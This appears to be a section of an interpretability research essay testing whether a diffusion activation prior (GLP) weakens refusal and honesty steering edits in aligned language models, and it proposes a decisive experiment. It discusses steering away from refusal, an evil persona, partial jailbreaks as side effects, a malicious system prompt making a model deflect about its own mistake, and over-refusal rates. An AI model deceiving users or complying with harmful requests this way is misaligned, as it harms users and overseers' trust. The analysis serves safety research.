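### The text matters more than the model

SAE studies have measured both mismatches. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE learned from two billion tokens of web text and rebuilds an activation from 100 of its 65,536 features. They measured the quality of the result by the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained:

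FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1.

Switching from web text to conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. The total increase of about 7–8% is small, which supports the view that web text covers most of what an aligned model does. But the change of text added about twice as much unexplained variance as the change of model. If GLP behaves in the same way, Luo and colleagues' transfer test measured only the smaller effect, that of changing the model.

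SAEs trained directly on the chat models and conversations did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The directly trained SAEs might do better still with more data, because each was trained on only half a billion tokens.

The Qwen models were an exception, with very little loss from either switch. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. That would explain why the base and chat versions are so similar, but it less obviously explains the small effect of the text, because the Qwen SAEs were also trained only on web pages. Whatever the cause, how well a correction fitted to a base model suits the aligned version may vary greatly between model families.

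Earlier work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also found that transfer varies between models. The forum post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports good transfer on Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but failure on the first version of Gemma 2B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that success depends on both the model and how developers fine-tuned it. Luo and colleagues tested GLP's transfer on one pair of models, so their result may not apply to others.

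One explanation for good transfer is that base and chat activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues found that this is only partly true. They ran both versions of each model on the same web text and compared the two activations for each token. In the middle layers, 17% of tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (a cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). For these tokens, they compared the SAE's error with the distance between the two models:

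ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

averaging the top and the bottom over tokens. The ratio fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's version of the chat activation was closer to the original than the base model's activation was. This is evidence against the crudest version of the pull, in which a base-fitted model simply replaces the chat state with the base one.

A weaker pull toward the base model would pass the same test. Because the ratio uses squared distances, a reconstruction that moved 55% of the way toward the base activation would score 0.3, and one that moved 84% would score 0.7. Most of the SAE's error probably has nothing to do with the base model, since SAEs also make errors on the models they were trained on. But the dispute is about whether the error points toward the base model, and the ratio measures only the error's size.

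### How well SAEs rebuild the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They calculated the refusal direction from the chat model's activations at the last token before its reply. They ranked the base SAE's features by how much more strongly each fires on harmful requests than on harmless ones, took the top 64, and looked for the weighted sum of their decoder vectors closest to the refusal direction. They did this twice, ranking the features once by the chat model's activations and once by the base model's.

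| How they chose the 64 features | Cosine with the refusal direction | Share of squared length recovered | Harmless requests refused after adding the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activity | 0.51 | 26% | About half |
| Base model's activity | 0.34 | 12% | Under 5% |

In thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a cosine close to 0, so both results are well above chance. Still, both directions miss most of the refusal direction. Behavior did not change in proportion to the cosine. The direction with a cosine of 0.51 made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while the one with 0.34 had almost no effect. A correction that removed a moderate part of the refusal direction could therefore change behavior greatly.

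The two sets had only 5 features in common. So the base model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but mostly with features the chat model doesn't use to refuse. Part of the gap may come from formatting, because the chat model received the requests inside its chat template and the base model received them as plain text followed by a line break.

The cosine of 0.51 does not measure the share of refusal that survives an SAE, because it comes from 64 features and a real reconstruction can draw on all 65,536. The ranking may also have picked some of the wrong features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that features chosen by contrasting two kinds of text may reflect incidental patterns in the text. That is a real possibility here, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in style.

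A 2024 experiment measured the reconstruction itself. It used four SAEs trained on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and text (the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, or LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots). Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. Each one reconstructed the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The experiment then recalculated the refusal direction from these reconstructions and compared it with the original.

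The SAEs trained on conversations rebuilt the direction better. The text also mattered more than the model, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. For GLP, this suggests that the web pages may be a bigger problem than the base model. It also complicates the idea of a pull toward base-model behavior, because much of the loss would occur even with a GLP fitted to the aligned model's activations on web pages.

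The experiment put every Pile document inside the same chat formatting as the conversations, so missing turn markers can't explain this result. The suggested explanation is that general writing about harm is common on the web while harmful requests to an assistant are rare, so an SAE with a limited number of features will learn one for harm in general before one for a request that the model is about to refuse. The web pages GLP was trained on contain few of these requests and also lack the turn markers.

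The evidence comes from one very small model with a single SAE for each combination, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. But Galichin and colleagues' results on text and model, from two larger families, are consistent with these, which makes the general conclusion more credible.

### How a good average can hide a lost direction

In the Qwen experiment, the usual measures of quality barely showed the problem with refusal. On the chat model's conversations, the SAE trained on the Pile explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the one trained on conversations. But it took more than 32 of the Pile SAE's features to match the refusal direction as well as a single feature from the other SAE did.

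A prior could delete an aligned model's refusal signal and barely change the average error. Suppose that the aligned model marks a request for refusal by moving the activation 10 units along one direction on one token in 1,000. A prior that deleted this movement completely would add 100 to the squared error on those tokens, but only 0.1 on average. Llama 8B's standardized activations have an average squared length of 4,096, so the increase would be 0.0024% of the variance, too small to notice next to the 7–8% that Galichin and colleagues measured.

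Prediction loss has the same problem. If losing the movement added 3 to the loss on one token in 1,000, the average would rise by 0.003, less than 4% of GLP's 0.0860 on the aligned model. On web text, the average might not rise at all, because the aligned model has no request to refuse.

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports a real case with similar proportions. The transferred SAEs failed on tokens whose activations had unusually large norms, such as the start-of-document marker. These made up less than 1% of activations, but the errors cascaded, and the researchers had to filter out these activations for much of their analysis.

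The part of an activation that a reconstruction misses can also matter more than its size suggests. Minder and colleagues split each activation in Gemma 2 2B into their crosscoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They then replaced one part at a time in the base model's activations with the chat model's version. Over whole responses, replacing the error brought the output slightly closer to the chat model's than replacing the reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens they scored, however, replacing the reconstruction worked more than twice as well. That is somewhat reassuring for refusal, since a model usually starts to refuse in its first few words. But this crosscoder was trained on both models and on conversations as well as web text, advantages that GLP does not have.

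SAE reconstructions seem to lose information about harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful intent in requests, then tested them on types of disguised request that had not appeared in training. Probes on the original activations were nearly perfect. Probes on SAE reconstructions were significantly worse, so the SAEs had removed or distorted something the probes needed to generalize. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap for probes built from SAE features. This again suggests that the training text is a large part of the problem but not all of it.

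*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from a different project, argues more generally that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Low reconstruction loss still makes it unlikely that GLP damages most of what an aligned model does, but it gives almost no information about any one rare state.

### New features or old ones in new places

If post-training mostly reuses features from the base model, a prior fitted to the base model should contain the features needed to represent the aligned model's states. If post-training creates new features, the prior may treat them as noise. Researchers disagree about which happens.

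Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reuses the base model's features but changes when they fire, which they call feature drift. They give refusal as one example. On the tokens where base and chat activations diverge, only 10–50% of the active features were the same in both, yet the base SAE still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* cites other work showing that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms or adds simple wrappers around abilities the model already had.

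Minder and colleagues looked for features that exist only in the chat model. Their crosscoder learns two directions for each feature, one in the base model and one in the chat model. A feature counts as chat-only if its base direction is close to zero in length. They found that the original training method produces many false positives, because it rewards short directions and can shrink the base direction to zero even when the base model has the concept. Most of the 3,176 features that this method labeled as chat-only failed a check for this problem.

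With a better training method, most of the chat-only features passed. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and fires more than three times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of requests that the model refuses.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders are biased against finding features that belong to only one model, because a shared feature reduces the error on both. So the original method could both mislabel shared features as new and miss some that are new.

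The two sides may be describing the same thing. Minder and colleagues say they can't tell a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations, and Galichin and colleagues call the latter drift. Galichin and colleagues' evidence is also incomplete, since three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length lay outside their best 64 features.

A correction treats new and old features differently only in degree. A feature that fires on some web pages has a higher retention factor than a completely new one, because the reference data varies somewhat along its direction and hardly at all along the new one's. Reuse therefore makes aligned states more likely to survive, but doesn't guarantee it. GLP learns how probable whole activations are, and an activation that combines features for apology, danger and dialogue may be very rare on the web even if each feature is common there.

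### Does post-training shift every activation?

The clearest example of a pull toward the base model relies on the assumption that post-training adds roughly the same shift to activations on every topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that such shifts exist in models fine-tuned on one topic. The researchers studied 33 models trained to state false facts, give bad advice, prefer cats or play a word-guessing game. They ran each model and the version before fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations during a chat, the model wrote text like its fine-tuning data.

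The shifts were strong enough for an AI agent to identify what a model had learned. An agent that could see the differences and ask the models five questions found the broad topic for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask fifty questions but couldn't see the differences found it for 39%.

For these models, a GLP fitted to the model before fine-tuning could produce the predicted pull toward base-model behavior. The GLP's inputs would contain a nearly constant shift that is absent from its training data, and it might remove part of that shift on every token, whatever the subject.

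Unlike narrow fine-tuning, the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model leaves little or no detectable trace on web text, the same paper found. Adding general web text to a narrow fine-tuning set removed most of the shift. In one model, one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents was enough. The researchers suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting that occurs because all the training examples share a topic.

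This counts against the simplest version of the pull argument for ordinary assistants. If post-training adds no constant shift, correction has none to remove. But the method detects differences that correspond to recognizable words and themes, so it might miss a change in tone or in readiness to refuse. It was also applied to web text, and an assistant's activations could look ordinary there but move far when a turn marker appears. A GLP trained only on web pages would treat that movement as unusual.

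### From SAEs to diffusion priors

SAEs and GLP rebuild activations differently, so the SAE results are only indirect evidence about GLP and could overstate how much it loses. An SAE describes each activation with a limited number of features and drops anything it has no feature for. GLP has no such limit, and it starts from a blend that still contains part of every component of the activation, so it can keep some of a direction that an SAE would lose completely.

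They could also be too optimistic. The SAE receives the whole activation, while GLP receives one that is half noise at t = 0.5 and must reconstruct the rest from its prior. An SAE also adds up features with no penalty for unusual combinations. If post-training mainly recombines old features, an SAE could reconstruct the result well while GLP moved it toward a more common combination.

The two kinds of model seem to learn much the same concepts. Hinjos and Urcelay compared them by finding the single GLP unit and the single SAE feature that best detected each of 110 biological concepts in protein models. On the larger of the two protein models, the GLP unit did better for 105 concepts. But for 101 of those, a probe that combined 20 SAE features did as well as the GLP unit, so the SAE held nearly all the same information, spread over more features.

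Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama 8B with 113 tasks on topics such as geography, public figures and biology. They scored each unit by how often it ranks a positive example above a negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.87 for GLP and 0.76 for the SAE. This is good evidence that GLP's units represent many concepts clearly, but weak evidence about correction, because the units received activations with little noise (t = 0.1) and a network can detect a concept internally without preserving it in its output. The tasks also came from general knowledge and language, which web text should cover best.

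Researchers could test this directly, without new training, by measuring GLP's prediction error token by token in an aligned model's conversations and checking whether it jumps at turn markers or at the start of a refusal. Luo and colleagues suggest that this error could flag unusual activations. Researchers could also repeat the Qwen experiment with GLP in place of the SAE. They would pass the aligned model's activations on harmful and harmless requests through GLP at several noise levels, recalculate the refusal direction and compare it with the original. Fitting one GLP to web pages and another to conversations from the same model would then show how much of any loss comes from the training text.

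Whether the prior covers an aligned model's states might depend on how researchers set up the conversations. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trains models, some with flow matching, to predict the activations of an answer before the language model writes its first token. According to the paper, the learned distribution is specific to the chat template and the rule for choosing each token. A GLP could therefore cover an assistant's states under one template but miss some under another.

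## Do safety edits survive correction?

A correction step could weaken an edit toward refusal or honesty while making the text read better. No published experiment seems to have tested this, but the published examples of GLP's corrections contain one indirect sign of weakening.

### Larger coefficients at the same fluency

Luo and colleagues print pairs of steered texts that are about equally fluent, one with correction and one without. In every pair, the corrected run used the larger steering coefficient.

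| Edit | Model | Coefficient without correction | Coefficient with correction | Ratio | Fluency without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | Llama 8B Instruct | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 34 and 34 |
| Positive sentiment | Llama 8B base | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 2.6 and 2.6 (lower is better) |
| SAE features | Llama 8B base | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.56 and 0.65 |

We would expect this if correction shrinks edits. If it kept two-thirds of the evil edit, a coefficient of 3.0 would leave the same edit as an uncorrected 2.0. In the bell-curve model at t = 0.5, correction keeps two-thirds of an edit along a direction with a standard deviation of about 0.9 in the reference data. The other two ratios correspond to standard deviations of about 1.1 and 2.3. All three values are plausible, but this is a weak test because any ratio above 1 corresponds to some standard deviation.

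The ratios also fit a correction that removes only damage and leaves the edit intact. The model could then take a larger edit before its fluency fell to 34. Shrinking the edit can't be the full explanation, because that alone would not have moved the frontier of concept against fluency outward. Both effects could be present.

The numbers are also rough. For personas, Luo and colleagues tested coefficients of 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0 but nothing in between, so the true ratio could be noticeably smaller or larger than 1.5. The SAE pair isn't matched exactly, since the corrected text was more fluent. The only aligned model has the highest ratio, but the three edits differ in too many other ways to attribute this to alignment.

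A better comparison would use the same small coefficient with and without correction. A weak edit does little damage, so there is little to repair, and a lower concept score with correction would suggest that correction shrinks the edit. The persona experiment included coefficients as low as 0.2, so the data for this comparison probably already exist.

### Other reasons an edit can be weak

If someone steers an aligned model toward refusal and then applies a correction, and the model hardly refuses more than it did before steering, the correction is only one possible cause.

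Aligned models may be hard to steer anyway. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models toward 60 concepts, such as carrots, using generic prompts like "Tell a story". Three steering methods worked on the base models but made their text much less fluent. On the instruction-tuned models, the same methods scored barely higher than no steering. These models followed the prompt and wrote fluently, but mostly left out the concept. The drop in effectiveness was smaller for steering away from toxic text.

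None of these experiments involved a correction step. A researcher who tested GLP on the base and aligned versions of a model and found weaker steering in the aligned one could therefore easily mistakenly attribute the difference to GLP.

The resistance is not universal. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma models. In a test of 50 concepts on the smaller model, adding a difference of averages raised the concept score by only 0.31 out of 2, while a method with learned directions at every layer raised it by 1.31. The persona edits also worked on Llama 8B Instruct. Macocco and colleagues' steered text was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text, so their edits may have been too small for those models.

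Refusal seems to be one of the easier behaviors to steer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered. The effect was strongest in Llama, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. Clark (2026) found in *AntiPaSTO* that the steerability of honesty varied with the stage of post-training across seven Olmo 3 models, although the results also varied a lot between random seeds.

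A steering vector can also go out of date. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a refusal vector that lost some of its effect on models whose later training had included steering. Recomputing the vector from the newer model did not fully restore that effect. Any test of correction should therefore use a vector computed from the model being steered, and first confirm that the edit works without correction.

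Some models recover while the edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability by describing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered trials, and never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

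Much of this recovery comes from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted more often than the steered model. About 95% of its new attempts were better, compared with only about half of the steered model's. They counted only explicit restarts, so recoveries without one could be more common than 3.8%.

Recovery is unlikely to explain much in Llama 8B, where it occurred in under 1% of trials, but it could matter in larger models. Recovery was most common when steering was strong enough to pull the model off topic but too weak to make the text repetitive. A correction that repaired strongly steered text might move the model into that range. The edit would then fail partly because the model had become coherent enough to detect that its answer was off topic, even if most of the edit remained. McKenzie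 and colleagues did not test edits toward refusal or honesty.

Finally, an edit can fail because it is too strong. Xu and colleagues assume that later layers decode off-manifold activations less reliably. If they are right, a model pushed far enough toward refusal may produce gibberish instead of a refusal, and a correction that removes part of the edit could increase the number of refusals.

In a related setting, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that fine-tuning could restore models' original behavior without reversing the edits built into their weights. We therefore have to measure the edit and the behavior separately.

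### How a loss could go unnoticed

The usual scores for steering measure only the target concept and fluency, so they could miss a loss of safety. For example, a model steered toward cheerfulness can score well on both and still have become more willing to explain how to make a weapon.

Studies tend to test either fluency or safety, but a weakened safety edit would show up only in a test of both. *SteeringSafety*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), covers 17 datasets on topics such as harmfulness, bias and hallucination, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* points out that it never checks whether the steered text is coherent. Yang and colleagues measure both fluency and safety, including jailbreaks and refusals, but their 23 methods do not include GLP.

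Siu and colleagues also found that steering one behavior regularly changes others. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B to contradict its source material less often, it became partially jailbroken and more biased in one setting, even though they had chosen a form of steering meant to limit side effects. So a drop in refusals after correction could be a side effect of the original edit. To find out, we need to measure refusals after the same edit without correction.

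Their measure of side effects would not show whether a model had moved toward its base version. It is the root-mean-square change over all the datasets that an edit did not target:

entanglement = √( average of (y_steered − y)² )

where y is the score on a dataset before steering. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that refuses 10 points more often gets the same result as one that refuses 10 points less often.

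Broken text creates another problem, because gibberish is harmless. Suppose that a strong edit toward refusal makes a model refuse 40% of harmful requests and answer the other 60% with nonsense. After correction, the model refuses 80% and complies with 20%, so refusals have doubled, but harmful answers have also risen from zero. This could happen without any pull toward the base model, because some of the nonsense would have been compliance if the model had been able to write coherently. The same effect may explain why In-Distribution Steering produced fluent advice on deceiving a doctor where an earlier method had produced gibberish.

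The choice of fluency measure also matters. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and a judge's fluency scores, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. The share of different words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with the judge's scores. A correction judged only by perplexity could therefore look good because it made the text more repetitive.

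### Harmful edits under the same correction

A correction that weakens safety edits should weaken harmful ones too. McKenzie and colleagues likewise say that recovery could protect a model from an attack on its activations but also interfere with steering meant to make it safer.

However, weakening a harmful edit does not necessarily make the model safer, because correction also changes the model's starting point. In the earlier example, the aligned model averages 2 along some direction, the reference data averages 0 and the retention factor is 0.29. We now assume that higher values along this direction mean safer behavior.

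| Edit | Value without correction | Value with correction |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (safety) | 3 | 0.86 |
| None | 2 | 0.57 |
| −1 (moderate harm) | 1 | 0.29 |
| −5 (extreme harm) | −3 | −0.86 |

Correction shrinks every edit by the same factor, but it makes the model safer only when the harmful edit has pushed the model past the base model's average, as in the last row.

So the same correction could protect against an extreme attack but make a mild one worse. It also means that shrinkage (the loss of part of the edit) and drift (the change that correction causes when there is no edit) need separate measurements.

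### A suitable safety edit

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* provides a good edit to test. In its experiments, Llama 3.3 70B played a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole while reviewing code. A malicious system prompt told the model to deflect when the affected user asked about the mistake. The paper tests three methods of steering the model toward honesty. Their best settings produced honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89.

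One of these methods, Steer-to-Target-Projection, is especially convenient. It learns a direction v̂ of length 1 that separates honest from dishonest answers, and a boundary m between the two groups. If a token's position ρ along that direction is below the boundary, the method moves it to a chosen target s:

h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h' = h otherwise

The target is the average position of honest activations, plus a chosen number of standard deviations. When that number is zero, every edited token sits at the honest average before correction, so we can measure how far correction moves it. If the token falls back below m, correction has undone the edit by the method's own standard.

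The target is also normal for the aligned model when it answers honestly, at least along v̂. A prior fitted to that model's honest conversations should therefore barely move the token, but one fitted to a base model run on web pages might move it. An ordinary steering vector with a large coefficient gives a less clear result because it may push the token outside the normal range of both models.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) builds refusal vectors from a model's own safety training data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. It tests them on models including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The same kind of data could supply conversations for fitting a prior, though the prior, the vector and the final test should each use different examples.

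Many current safety edits apply only to some inputs. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several methods that steer toward refusal when a request looks harmful and otherwise don't intervene. If correction ran on every token, it would change harmless conversations that the edit was designed to leave alone. Correcting only the edited tokens would avoid this and would be worth including as a separate condition.

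### A decisive experiment

Llama 3.1 8B is the natural starting point because Luo and colleagues have already fitted a GLP to its base version. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained and released three safety-tuned models built directly from that base model, which can serve as the aligned versions. They measured how often each one complied with harmful requests and its rate of over-refusal, which is how often it refused harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

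| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned on answers with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 1.2% | 34.4% |

The preference-trained model is the best choice for this test because it differs most from the base model in harmful compliance and substantially in over-refusal. If correction pulls it toward base behavior, harmful compliance should rise and over-refusal should fall. A stronger refusal edit would do the reverse. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reasoning would not work, because its over-refusal was 0.8%, against 0.4% in its base model, which left almost no room for a fall.

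Layer 15, which GLP corrects, also seems suitable. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that in the Llama models, early layers recognize harm and layers from 16 onward carry out the refusal. GLP would therefore act just before the model uses the information about harm.

The experiment needs four priors, one for each combination of model (base or aligned) and text (web pages or conversations). They should have the same architecture and the same amount of training data. Training the three missing priors would take only about 17 GPU-days at most, since the longest of Luo and colleagues' training runs took 5.6 days on a single A100 GPU. Collecting a billion tokens' worth of activations for each prior would take additional compute.

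Each prior would then correct the aligned model at t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 under five conditions: no edit, an edit toward refusal, one away from refusal, one toward honesty and one toward an evil persona. With the uncorrected runs, this makes 65 combinations at each edit strength. The unedited base model, given the same dialogue formatting, is the reference for base behavior.

Inside the model, the fraction of the edit that survives is

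r = ( mean⟨c(h + αv), v̂⟩ − mean⟨c(h), v̂⟩ ) / (α‖v‖)

where c is the correction, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, ⟨·, v̂⟩ is a position along it and ‖v‖ is the vector's original length. Subtracting the corrected activation without an edit removes the drift, so that r measures only shrinkage. Both runs should read the same text and start from the same random noise. The drift is mean⟨c(h), v̂⟩ − mean⟨h, v̂⟩.

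The corrected model has to be compared with two uncorrected ones. The first uses the same edit coefficient and shows what a user would lose by turning correction on. The second has its coefficient multiplied by r, so that both runs contain the same amount of the edit. If the corrected model refuses less often than the second, correction has changed something besides the size of the edit. A further run could restore each activation's position along v̂ after correction. If the refusals came back, they had been lost because correction moved activations along that direction.

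To measure behavior, judges should sort answers to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text. Nguyen and colleagues counted over-refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, which would miss a damaged refusal. Judges should also note the stated reason for refusing, because *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* found that different refusal directions produced different reasons. A model that used to refuse because a request was dangerous might instead say it doesn't know the answer.

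Honesty needs its own test, such as the scenarios about concealed failures. For distance from the base model, we can compare how probable an answer is under the two unsteered models:

B = average over tokens of ( log p_base − log p_aligned )

B rises when the text becomes more probable under the base model relative to the aligned one. Broken text is improbable under both models, so some of its effect on B cancels. We can remove more of that effect by comparing two priors that leave the text equally coherent. If B is higher with the base model's prior, repair alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

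A small pull toward the base model would be easier to detect in harmful compliance than in over-refusal. If correction moved the preference-trained model a tenth of the way to its base model, harmful compliance would rise from 1.2% to 7.6%, and Nguyen and colleagues' 420 harmful prompts should be enough to detect that rise. Over-refusal would fall from 34.4% to 31.6%, which is well within the uncertainty of their 250 harmless prompts. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 4,300 prompts per condition, or fewer if every condition used the same prompts.

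### What each view predicts

| Comparison | Correction pulls toward the base model | Correction only removes damage | The reference data decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, base model's web-page prior | More harmful compliance, less over-refusal, higher B | Almost no change | A change, but not necessarily toward the base model |
| Edit toward refusal | Fewer refusals than without correction, even among coherent answers | At least as many refusals, in more coherent text | Depends on the prior |
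| Moderate edit away from refusal | More harmful compliance than without correction, even among coherent answers | The same gain in coherence as for the edit toward refusal | Depends on the prior |
| Switching the prior from the base to the aligned model, still on web pages | Most of the loss disappears | No difference | Some of the loss may remain |
| Switching the prior from web pages to conversations, still on the base model | Most of the loss remains | No difference | Much of the loss may disappear |

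The last two rows matter most for distinguishing a pull toward the base model from a more general bias toward the reference data. SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction better when trained on conversations, even with a base model's activations, so changing the text could plausibly help more than changing the model. If so, correction would still threaten safety edits, but the problem would be better described as a pull toward web text.

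Some results would be hard to interpret. If correction reduced both refusals and over-refusals without raising B, it might have degraded the information about the user's request. If r were high but refusals still fell, the cause would probably be drift or a change along a direction other than the steering vector.

A much smaller version could come first, using the existing GLP and Nguyen and colleagues' preference-trained model. It would test the unedited model on the 420 harmful prompts, with and without correction at t = 0.5. If harmful compliance stayed near 1.2% with correction, a large drift toward the base model's willingness to comply would be unlikely for this model. Correction could still shrink a safety edit, so the next test would cover edits toward refusal and honesty.

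## Can a corrected edit produce behavior the base model never showed?

Correction may weaken an edit, but the user can often compensate with a larger coefficient. If correction made some states impossible, no coefficient would be large enough. A theorem from Bayesian statistics seems to imply such a limit. If the prior gives a state zero probability, so does the posterior, whatever the evidence. If this applied to GLP, an aligned model under correction could never do anything that depends on a state the base model lacks.

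### What the theorem rules out

Stuart's 2010 survey, *Inverse problems*, is a standard source on the Bayesian approach. Dashti and Stuart (2013), in *The Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems*, prove the result in a form that covers any number of dimensions. For a set of states A,

posterior(A) = (1/Z) ∫_A L(x) prior(dx)

where L(x) is the likelihood of the measurement if the true state is x, and Z is the average of L over the whole prior. If the prior gives A no probability, the integral is zero, and so is the posterior probability of A. Mathematicians say that the posterior is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. In the earlier example, a reader who is certain that nobody is called Jame will treat "Jame" as a typing error however often the friend repeats it.

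Dashti and Stuart conclude that "almost sure properties built into the prior will be inherited by the posterior" and that only data with an infinite amount of information could change those properties.

If the likelihood is above zero everywhere, the posterior excludes nothing that the prior allows. GLP adds Gaussian noise, so any clean state could have produced the blend, even if the probability is very small. A correction that sampled exactly from the posterior would therefore exclude only the states that the prior excludes. GLP's deterministic sampler does not draw from the posterior, but an exact version of it would also end only at states the prior allows. The strong claim thus depends on which states have a prior probability of exactly zero, rather than a very small one.

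### Improbable is not impossible

Suppose activations along one direction follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one value in a billion lies above 6, so the largest of GLP's billion training values would be near 6. Steering the activation to 8 would put it beyond anything in the training data.

If GLP has learned the bell curve exactly, correction at t = 0.5 brings the value down to 5.7 on average, but random noise makes the result exceed 6 about 31% of the time. The result almost always exceeds 6 if t is 0.2 instead, or if t stays at 0.5 and the edit is to 12. A bell curve's density never reaches zero, so a large enough edit can reach any value.

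If the prior is flat between −6 and 6 and zero outside, the posterior average can never exceed 6. At t = 0.5, an edit to 12 with no noise along this direction gives an average of about 5.8, and an edit to 100 would bring it closer to 6.

It isn't clear which of these GLP resembles. A flow whose velocity stays smooth down to t = 0 maps the whole space onto itself, so it excludes no points. For a flow to end only on a thin surface, its velocity has to grow without limit as the noise vanishes. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that trained diffusion models show this growth, and argues that they can learn distributions confined to such a surface.

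More recent theory suggests that exclusion is easier. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) proves that a diffusion model can end exactly on the data manifold even when its denoiser has large errors and its time steps are not small. The model may still get the probabilities on the manifold wrong. In an example from *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds* (2022), the data were spread evenly around a circle, and the generated points all lay on the circle but crowded together on one part of it.

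These results apply only loosely to GLP. They depend on the data lying on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, which nobody has established for middle-layer activations. GLP also uses flow matching, and in the experiments of *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?* (2025), none of the flow-matching variants produced samples within the data's region as reliably as score-based diffusion models.

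GLP's last denoising move, from t = 0.026 to 0, suggests a looser limit. By the formula for û, it replaces the blend with E[z_0 | z_t], the network's estimate of the average clean activation given that blend. A perfect estimate would be a weighted average of normal activations, so it could not be more extreme than all of them in any direction. It could still fall between them, at a point no text has produced. A real network has to extrapolate when a strong edit gives it an unfamiliar blend, so GLP's output may exceed even this limit.

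A diffusion model can also memorize its data and return only training examples, which would exclude anything new. GLP is unlikely to do this because it was trained on about four trillion numbers, each used once, and has only 3.4 billion parameters to store them.

### Generators with a limited range

Some methods do exclude states completely. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has numbers. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, did this with a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given measurements y = Ax* + η of an unknown image x*, where A is a known matrix and η is noise, they search for the z that minimizes

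‖A G(z) − y‖²

and return G(z). The result is always an image that the generator can produce. For one common type of network, they prove that with enough random measurements the error is very likely to satisfy

‖G(z) − x*‖ ≤ 6 · min‖G(z') − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε

where ε measures how far the search fell short of the best z. The first term on the right is six times the distance from the true image to the closest one in the generator's range. Additional measurements do not reduce it.

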